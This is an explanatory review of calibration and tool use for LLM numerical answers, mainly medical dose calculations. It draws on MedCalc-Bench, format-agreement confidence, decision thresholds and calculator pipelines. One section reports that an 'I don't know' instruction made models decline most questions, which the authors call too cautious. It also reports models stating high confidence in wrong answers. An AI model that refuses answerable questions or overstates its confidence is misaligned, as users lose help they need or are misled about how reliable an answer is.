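Agreement between several attempts at the same question can also serve as a confidence score, and it needs neither a calibration set nor token probabilities. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (Voss, 2026) compares two ways of getting the attempts. The first samples several answers to the same prompt. The second gives the model the same table in four file formats (Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV) and uses the share of formats that lead to the most common answer as the confidence score. The table's contents are the same in every format, so the answer should be too.

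The main test used 2,000 questions about Wikipedia tables and accepted numerical answers within 1%. All five models were very overconfident when they stated a percentage.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Share right | ECE, stated | ECE, format agreement | AUROC, stated | AUROC, format agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 76.2% | 0.234 | 0.105 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9% | 65.5% | 0.235 | 0.088 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
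| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 69.3% | 0.292 | 0.124 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 65.6% | 0.300 | 0.165 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.5% | 69.0% | 0.302 | 0.169 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

Using format agreement instead of stated confidence cut the ECE by 44% to 63%. It made right and wrong answers much easier to tell apart in every model except Gemini, whose stated confidence was already informative. GPT-4o's results for format agreement come from only 500 of the questions. More than 85% of answers were right when all four formats agreed, and under 40% were right when fewer than three did. The score is still somewhat overconfident because full agreement counts as 100% confidence.

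Voss concludes that four formats work as well as five repeated samples and cost 20% less. That holds for separating Llama's right answers from its wrong ones on the Wikipedia tables, where the AUROC was 0.74 with formats and 0.75 with samples. On a harder set of 836 questions, repeated sampling did better for all three models Voss tested with both methods, and Llama's AUROC was 0.85 with samples and 0.78 with formats. The two methods seem to catch partly different errors, since combining them raised Llama's AUROC on the Wikipedia tables to 0.82. None of the five models is current, and the questions mix numbers with names and other facts.

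When the numbers were ratings, agreement among repeated ratings did worse than stated confidence. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, had models rate texts from 0 to 100 for qualities such as politeness. A rating counted as correct if it was within a fixed tolerance of the human rating. They measured agreement as the largest share of repeated ratings that fit within a window twice as wide as the tolerance.

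| Model | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.466 | 0.654 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.354 | 0.568 |

The window may explain why, since agreement on a number depends on how close two answers have to be to count as the same. With a tolerance of 10 points, the window is 20 points wide, so a model that always rates a text between 60 and 75 gets 100% agreement among its answers, even if people rate the text 30.

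### Errors that the model repeats

Agreement measures how much a model's answers vary, so it can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time. If a model has learned the wrong dose per kilogram, it may write 112.5 mL on every attempt and get an agreement score of 100%. Changing the layout of the question wouldn't help either, because the wrong value comes from the model's memory. GPT-5.6-terra made repeated errors of this kind on DoseBench.

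Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much harder errors are to detect when a model repeats them. They compared each model's most likely answer with 15 further samples and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. On science and trivia questions, a standard measure of agreement between answers separated right answers from other errors well, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 across four models. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54, about as good as guessing or worse.

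In Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed about the same or rose slightly. If this trend continues in newer models, checking whether sampled answers agree will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

A second model can catch some self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated only 9.6% of those made by Qwen2.5-14B. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a probe on the second model's hidden states as it processed the first model's answer. Combining this probe with one on the first model raised the AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors on trivia from 0.85 to 0.93.

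These results don't separate numbers from other facts. Two models that learned the same outdated tax rate would still agree on it, so a second model is less useful where both learned from the same old pages.

### Rescaling a stated percentage

A developer can also correct a model's confidence percentages with a curve fitted to its past answers. If the model was right on 60% of the questions where its stated confidence was 90%, the curve changes 90% to 60%. A common version, *Platt scaling*, uses an S-shaped curve. In the test with ratings, it cut GPT-5-mini's ECE from 0.533 to 0.031.

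Wang, Deng and Yang warn that the corrected percentages often bunch together near the model's average accuracy. When that happens, they are little help in choosing which doses to recheck, even though the correction looks nearly complete.

They prefer temperature scaling, which sharpens or flattens all the percentages by a single factor. Their own results give little support for this. After temperature scaling, GPT-5-mini's Brier score was 0.249, almost the same as the 0.25 for a model that always gives 50% confidence. After Platt scaling, it was 0.157, which is much better.

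A curve that always rises can't change how answers rank by confidence, so it can't improve the AUROC. In Voss's study, Platt scaling cut Llama's ECE from 0.315 to 0.029 but left its AUROC at 0.518. Adding facts about the table and the question, such as the number of rows and the question's length, raised the AUROC to 0.619. For doses, a similar correction could account for whether the question involves a child or a change of units, though none of these studies tested that.

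### When to answer and when to check

A calibrated probability is useful only if it leads to a decision. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is right, *H* the harm of a wrong answer and *C* the cost of asking for more information or checking a reference. Answering is the better choice if the expected harm is below the cost of the check:

$$(1 - p)\,H < C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{C}{H}$$

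If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as having to run a check, the model should answer without checking only when it is more than 95% sure. This threshold is correct if a check always finds the error. If checks find only 90% of errors, they prevent 90% of the expected harm, so the required confidence is slightly lower.

For numbers, *H* depends on the direction and size of the error. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of giving the right syrup dose and a 5% chance of misplacing the decimal point. In made-up units, the burden of a call to the pharmacist is 10, the harm from a tenfold overdose is 1,000, and the harm from a tenfold underdose of this painkiller is 50.

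| Possible error | Chance | Harm | Expected harm | Cost of calling | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times too much | 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | call |
| Ten times too little | 5% | 50 | 2.5 | 10 | answer |

The confidence is 95% in both cases, but the decisions differ because the required confidence is 99% if the likely error is an overdose and 80% if it is an underdose. For a drug that prevents seizures, an underdose could be the more harmful error. A single threshold for all doses would be too strict for some and too lax for others.

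Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, measured how well a threshold on the probability of a model's answer letter separates right answers from wrong ones, using 2,522 multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams. GPT-4o got 89% of them right. With the best threshold, 98% of its answers above the threshold were right, compared with 66% of those below. The answers above the threshold included 79% of all its right answers and 13% of all its wrong ones.

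A doctor who checked every answer below the threshold would check about 28% of all answers, and two-thirds of those checked would be right. Results on new questions would probably be slightly worse, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same questions. An answer letter is also a single token, while a dose may take several, with the dangerous uncertainty in only one.

Another approach is to state a scoring rule in the prompt and let the model choose whether to answer. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4. Under this rule, answering is worthwhile only above 70% confidence. The prompt also asked for a confidence score and listed five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. The table shows GPT-5 mini's results on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many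 about little-known facts.

| Method | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| Payoffs, confidence score and principles | 36 | 20 | 44 |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 38 | 18 | 44 |
| Instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 23 | 6 | 71 |

The full prompt removed 32 wrong answers compared with the plain question, but also 9 right ones. A simple threshold on stated confidence did slightly better for GPT-5 mini, while the full prompt did better for the other two models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B.

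Under Zong and colleagues' own payoffs, GPT-5 mini would score about 45 points per 100 questions with the "I don't know" instruction, compared with 34 with the full prompt. They regard the instruction as too cautious, and it did make Llama 3 8B decline almost every question. The best method depends on how bad a missing answer is for the user.

GPT-5 mini also didn't follow the payoffs closely. With the full prompt, 36% of the answers it gave were wrong, although the 70% threshold should allow at most 30%. In a further test, apparently without the principles, the share of wrong answers stayed at about 42% when the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 1 to 100, even though the model should then have answered only when more than 99% sure. Raising the reward for "I don't know" to 40 cut that share to 28.5%, but a model that followed those payoffs would never answer, since a right answer earns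 only 1. Where errors are serious, it is therefore safer to have a separate program apply the threshold than to describe the payoffs in the prompt and leave the decision to the model.

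## Calculators, code and reference look-up

A model can also use a separate program to produce the number itself, by sending a sum to a calculator, writing a short script to be run, or looking up a value in a reference work. Each tool removes some errors and passes others on, so the reliability of the final number depends on which steps the tool takes over.

### Seven steps to a dose

| Step | In the syrup example | Possible error | Does a calculator prevent it? |
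|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the quantity | volume of a single dose | working out the daily total | no |
| Extract the inputs | 39.7 lb, 24 mg per mL | using the strength of the drops | no |
| Choose the formula or source | 15 mg per kg | using an adult dose | only if the rule is built in |
| Convert units | 39.7 lb = 18 kg | taking pounds for kilograms | only if it asks for the unit |
| Calculate | 18 × 15 ÷ 24 = 11.25 | misplacing the decimal point | yes |
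| Check limits | 270 mg is an acceptable dose | skipping the check | only if limits are built in |
| Report | 11.25 mL | copying it as 112.5 mL | only if the program prints the answer |

Suppose a parent writes that a child weighs 39.7, meaning pounds, and the model passes 39.7 to a calculator that takes its input in kilograms. The calculator multiplies 39.7 by 15 mg per kg, divides by 24 mg per mL, and returns 24.8125 mL. The arithmetic is correct, but the dose is more than twice what the child needs. Looking up the dosing rule wouldn't reveal the error, because 15 mg per kg is the right rule.

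### MedCalc-Bench

Most of the evidence on these steps comes from MedCalc-Bench (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a test with 1,047 questions. Each question gives a patient note, averaging about 530 words, and asks for one value from one of 55 medical calculators. Of the calculators, 36 use an equation, for example to estimate kidney function from a blood test, and the other 19 add up points for criteria such as age or high blood pressure. Most equation answers count as correct if they are within 5% of the reference value, while dates and point scores must match exactly.

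GPT-4 got 20.8% of the questions right when it answered directly and 37.9% when it reasoned step by step. With a worked example for the same calculator in the prompt, it got 50.9% right. Khandekar and colleagues sorted the errors by the first step that went wrong:

| GPT-4's answers | Step by step | With a worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 38% | 51% |
| Wrong formula or rule | 35% | 20% |
| Wrong input from the note | 19% | 13% |
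| Wrong arithmetic | 8% | 16% |

GPT-4 sorted the errors, and a manual check of 200 found its sorting 89% accurate. Arithmetic errors became more common with the worked example, probably because GPT-4 now reached the arithmetic in answers where it would otherwise have got the formula wrong. In one case, it calculated a patient's LDL cholesterol as 215 − 10 − 385 ÷ 5 and wrote 142 instead of 128. A calculator would have corrected that, but even with perfect arithmetic, GPT-4 would have got at most about 67% of the questions right.

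A right answer can also include a wrong step. When *From Scores to Steps* (2025) assesses the formula, the inputs and the arithmetic separately, GPT-4o's accuracy falls from 62.7% to 43.6%. That suggests about three in ten of its right answers included a mistake in at least one step.

MedCalc-Bench's reference answers have problems too. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 helped to derive them, as *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) points out, although medical professionals checked the extracted values. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's calculators. In one score, a misspelt variable name meant that no patient got points for liver disease. In a calculator for opioid doses, the factor for fentanyl patches was 0.13 instead of 2.4, an eighteenfold difference.

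Newer studies mostly use a corrected version with 1,100 questions. Krohn-Grimberghe tested the effect of including the formula or scoring rules in the prompt. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) built executable calculators for *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, which also quotes Anthropic's own result for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| System | Right |
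|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V, no formula in the prompt | 51.9% |
| GLM-4.6V, formula in the prompt | 81.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, writing and running Python | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, using calculators written by GPT-5.5 | 86.7% |

Supplying the formula raised GLM-4.6V's accuracy by almost 30 points. Both of its runs had access to Python, and Krohn-Grimberghe suspects that the model sometimes used it unprompted, so its 51.9% accuracy may overstate how well it does without tools. The accuracy of a related model, GLM-4.7, rose from 36.0% to 85.5% on a sample of 275 questions.

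The ceiling is probably around 95%. In Krohn-Grimberghe's test, GPT-5.2-Thinking, with search and other tools, solved 140 of the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V had missed in its best run. Adding these to GLM-4.6V's 902 correct answers gives 94.7%. This assumes that GPT-5.2-Thinking would also have solved all 902, which Krohn-Grimberghe didn't test. None of these scores is for a flagship model of late 2026.

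### Plain answers, written code and ready-made calculators

The cleanest evidence on code comes from Ming, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding*. They trained small models on MedCalc-Bench either to write the answer directly or to write a script that calculates it. With scripts instead of direct answers, accuracy rose from 33.4% to 54.4% for LLaMA3-8B and from 37.3% to 57.9% for Mistral-7B.

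Ming and colleagues also built a test in which a model counts the readings in an intensive-care record that meet a condition, such as being above a threshold. LLaMA3-8B's counts were right 75.1% of the time when it answered directly and 97.6% when it wrote scripts. The share of relevant readings it extracted correctly also rose, from 52.4% to 82.1%. An interpreter can't read the record for the model, so writing a script must itself have improved extraction, perhaps because it makes the model write out each reading before counting.

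*Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations* (Goodell, Chu and colleagues, 2025) compared reference look-up, a code interpreter and purpose-built calculators over 10,000 trials. The purpose-built calculators helped most, cutting the share of wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based models and from 88% to 16% for LLaMa-based ones.

Zhong and colleagues combined look-up, code and ready-made calculators. For each of the 55 calculators, GPT-5.5 looked up the rules and wrote a program. It then ran the program on eight past questions and had up to four rounds to repair it. After that, the small model Qwen3-8B only had to read the patient note and fill in a form with the inputs.

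| How Qwen3-8B answered | Right |
|---|---|
| Directly | 14.0% |
| Step by step | 31.6% |
| With one worked example | 62.7% |
| After training to answer the questions | 69.5% |
| With GPT-5.5's calculators, no training | 83.7% |
| With GPT-5.5's calculators, after training to extract inputs | 86.7% |

Some of this gain comes from GPT-5.5's knowledge, since it is a much stronger model than Qwen3-8B. The quality of the programs matters even more, because executing a program exactly helps little if it contains the wrong rule. When GPT-5.5 wrote the programs without looking up the rules or repairing its mistakes, the trained system got only 73.3% right, less than four percentage points better than trained Qwen3-8B without a calculator.

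### Errors that survive the calculator

Zhong and colleagues' best system got 146 questions wrong. They attribute 80 of these errors to the inputs and 66 to the programs.

One input error occurred in a question about a patient's HEART score, which estimates the risk of serious heart trouble in people with chest pain. The patient's note mentioned taking atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, but Qwen3-8B didn't infer high cholesterol from it, so the program's total was 4 instead of 5.

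One program made an error when converting 162.935 mg of the steroid hydrocortisone into an equivalent dose of dexamethasone. The model extracted all the inputs correctly, but the program searched for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", found it inside the longer name and applied the factor for the wrong drug. It returned 4.89 mg instead of the reference answer of 6.03 mg. This 19% error is hard to spot because 4.89 mg looks like an ordinary result, and it will recur whenever someone asks about hydrocortisone.

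Testing each program on eight random examples didn't expose this bug, and building calculators automatically on a larger scale carries the same risk. *AgentMD* describes a system that built 2,164 calculators from published papers, with an accuracy of just over 85% in quality checks, so a hospital that adopted such a collection would still have to find the faulty ones.

Accuracy per input can also make a system look safer than it is. The trained Qwen3-8B extracted 97.5% of inputs correctly, but the average calculator needs about six inputs. If errors were independent, about 14% (1 − 0.975⁶) of questions would have at least one wrong input. The 80 input errors amount to only 7% of questions, probably because mistakes cluster in a few difficult calculators and some don't change the result.

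### Choosing the calculator

MedCalc-Bench questions name the value to calculate, which makes them considerably easier to answer. A doctor is more likely to ask how to assess a patient's risk of stroke and bleeding, and a parent to ask how much syrup to give. In *MedCalc-Pro*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested both situations with the same system, which searches 77 calculators and runs the relevant ones.

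The open model gpt-oss-120b had an F1 score of 99.6% for calculator selection when the question named the calculator. Its score fell to 60.0% when the question described only a clinical goal and the case called for several calculators. F1 penalizes both missing a needed calculator and picking an unneeded one. The share of correct final values fell from 80.2% to 59.5%.

Part of the drop may come from how answers were marked. Zhao and colleagues created most of the multi-calculator cases by merging MedCalc-Bench questions about the same patient, then had GPT-5.1 write a new question. A calculator that suits the patient but did not appear in the original questions would count as a wrong choice.

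The system was also less reliable with calculators that needed more inputs. Across the test, it got 68.9% of values right when the calculator needed at most three inputs and 42.8% when it needed more than seven. The syrup dose needs three inputs (the weight, the dose per kilogram and the strength).

### Safeguards on the numbers

A program can check a number before anyone sees it, but each check catches only certain mistakes. The table shows five checks applied to two errors from the syrup example. The 1,000 mg limit is the adult single dose on the Extra Strength label.

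| Safeguard | Pounds taken for kilograms (24.8 mL) | Decimal point misplaced (112.5 mL) |
|---|---|---|
| Attach a unit to every value | catches it if the model records "lb" | misses it |
| Reject any dose above 1,000 mg | misses it (595 mg) | catches it (2,700 mg) |
| Calculate again from the same inputs | misses it | catches it |
| Cite the source of the dosing rule | misses it | misses it |
| Stop if an input is missing | catches it if the parent gave no unit | misses it |

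A limit per kilogram would also miss the pound error, because the program would calculate the limit from the same wrong weight. Checking the weight against the child's age could catch it, since 39.7 kg is far too heavy for a typical five-year-old. A second calculation helps only if someone reads the inputs again, because otherwise it will also give 24.8 mL.

Zhao and colleagues measured the combined effect of several such checks. Before running a calculator, their system confirms that every input is present, has the right type and a suitable unit, and is one of the allowed options if there is a list. The model then compares the inputs with the patient's record. If any check fails, the system extracts the inputs again. Without these checks, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 59.5% to 53.4% on cases with several calculators, and from 75.8% to 64.5% on cases where one calculator depends on another's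 result. The second group had only 62 cases, so the difference is seven cases. The experiment doesn't show which check was responsible.

Even with all the checks in place, unit errors made up 75 of the 936 errors that Zhao and colleagues list for questions with a single calculator. A unit check compares the label with the unit the calculator requires, so if the calculator takes kilograms and the model has written "39.7 kg" for a child who weighs 39.7 lb, the check misses the error.

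In Zhong and colleagues' system, the form specifies the type and permitted units of every input, and Qwen3-8B also receives three completed examples. Removing both lowered accuracy by 7.6 points. The model must leave missing measurements blank, but the system records any yes-or-no criterion absent from the note as "no". That may be reasonable for a thorough hospital note, but it would be risky in a chat with someone who hasn't thought to mention their liver disease.

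Stopping for a missing input is still mostly a proposal. Zhao and colleagues chose new cases whose notes contained all the necessary information, and they left follow-up questions to future work. Neither team tested numerical limits or an independent second calculation. Both systems keep or check the evidence behind a number, but neither study measured whether a citation helps readers find mistakes. DoseBench suggests that a correct source isn't enough, because giving models drug facts raised their accuracy without reliably reducing false approvals.

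### Confidence after a tool call

None of these medical studies collected confidence estimates from the systems. Zhong and colleagues' best system was right 86.7% of the time, so a model using it that claimed to be "99% sure" because a calculator had done the sum would be overconfident by about 12 points.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng et al., 2026) measured how tools change a model's stated confidence. It tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, in three settings: without tools, with tools it could use when prompted, and after reinforcement learning on tool use. The tools were a search tool for factual questions and a code interpreter for mathematics problems. The table shows the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three settings, where lower is better.

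| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA | search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 | code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 | code | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500 | code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Search raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers, while code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the kind of feedback, since search returns noisy text that can seem to support a wrong answer and running code gives a definite result. But the two tools were tested on different subjects, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the tool from that of the questions. Merely prompting the model to use code also lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.4% to 48.6%, and some of the drop in confidence may reflect difficulty using the tool.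 After training, its confidence in wrong answers was still 87–89%.

Xuan and colleagues group calculators with code interpreters, but the syrup example suggests the two may affect a model's confidence differently. Faulty code often crashes or prints something absurd, so the model has a sign that something is wrong. A calculator given 39.7 kg returns a plausible-looking 24.8125 mL and no warning, so it could affect confidence more like a misleading search result does. No experiment seems to have tested this.

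Training can reduce the overconfidence. Xuan and colleagues trained three Qwen models with 3 to 7 billion parameters to search and state a confidence *c*, using this reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\bigl(1 - (1-c)^2\bigr) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2\,c^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A right answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one never more than 0. With the plain Brier reward, a right answer with zero confidence earns no more than a wrong one with zero confidence. The new reward closes that gap, but it favours honesty only if the two weights are equal. For a model with a probability *p* of being right, the confidence that earns the most on average is

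$$c = \frac{\beta_1\,p}{\beta_1\,p + \beta_2\,(1-p)}$$

This equals *p* when β₁ and β₂ are the same. If β₁ were twice β₂, a model with a 50% chance of being right would do best by stating 67%.

Compared with the baselines, calibration training of this kind cut expected calibration error by up to 68% and improved AUROC by up to 17%. The tests included questions from *SimpleQA Verified*, which the models had not trained on. The main results don't separate numbers from names and other facts.

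### The case for dedicated numerical models

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, a position paper from September 2026, argues that adding tools to a language model is not enough for decisions such as pricing insurance or treating patients. It proposes "Large Quantitative Models", trained on a field's records rather than on text about them. Such a model would hold an explicit map of the field, trace every output to the records behind it, give ranges with guaranteed coverage, and abstain when it has too little evidence. A language model would only translate the user's request into a query and put the result into words.

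The mathematical part of the argument concerns information that a description leaves out. Suppose a question has *m* possible answers, and a description of the data leaves η bits of uncertainty about which is right. Any model that sees only the description is then wrong with a probability of at least

$$\frac{\eta - 1}{\log_2(m-1)}$$

If a note says only that a patient had "a low dose", and this leaves 8 of 101 possible doses equally likely, η is 3 and the lower bound on the error rate is 2 ÷ 6.64, or about 30%. The actual error rate is 87.5%, since a guess among eight equally likely doses is right one time in eight. The bound doesn't depend on model size, so a larger model can't recover the missing dose.

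This is correct, but it has little bearing on the syrup calculation. Writing down "18 kg" and "15 mg per kg" loses no information, and all the data for the calculation fits in one message. The paper accepts that supplying the data in the prompt works for small, self-contained tasks. Its remaining objections are that the model still samples its output, so the same question may get different answers, and that nobody can trace how the model arrived at a number.

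The paper largely agrees with the suggestion to give language models tools. Once a calculator does the arithmetic and a database supplies the data, the tool is doing the reasoning and the language model is the interface. It disagrees about code that a language model writes anew for each question, because that code may differ from one run to the next. Zhong and colleagues avoid much of this problem by writing each program once and reusing it. Their hydrocortisone program also shows that reproducible results can be wrong, because it returns the same wrong dose every time.

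The evidence for dedicated models is thin so far. The paper's one detailed test comes from network security, where a numerical model decided how to investigate suspicious logins and a language model only wrote the summary. Of the events it flagged, 91% were real attacks, and it found 87% of the attacks in the test. But the paper compares it with other specialised detectors, not with a language model making the same decisions, and acknowledges that the system doesn't meet the paper's full definition. One of the paper's three authors helped build that system, and all three are affiliated with a company that develops the kind of model they propose.

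Questions from the public pose a more practical difficulty, because much has to happen before any calculation begins. DoseBench's crude rule program could process only about one question in six. The paper's design leaves this preparatory work to the language model. In Zhong and colleagues' system, more than half of the remaining errors arose at this stage. If the language model wrongly passes on a weight of 39.7 kg, a numerical model can give a perfectly calibrated range for a child of that weight, and the parent will still measure out more than twice the right dose.
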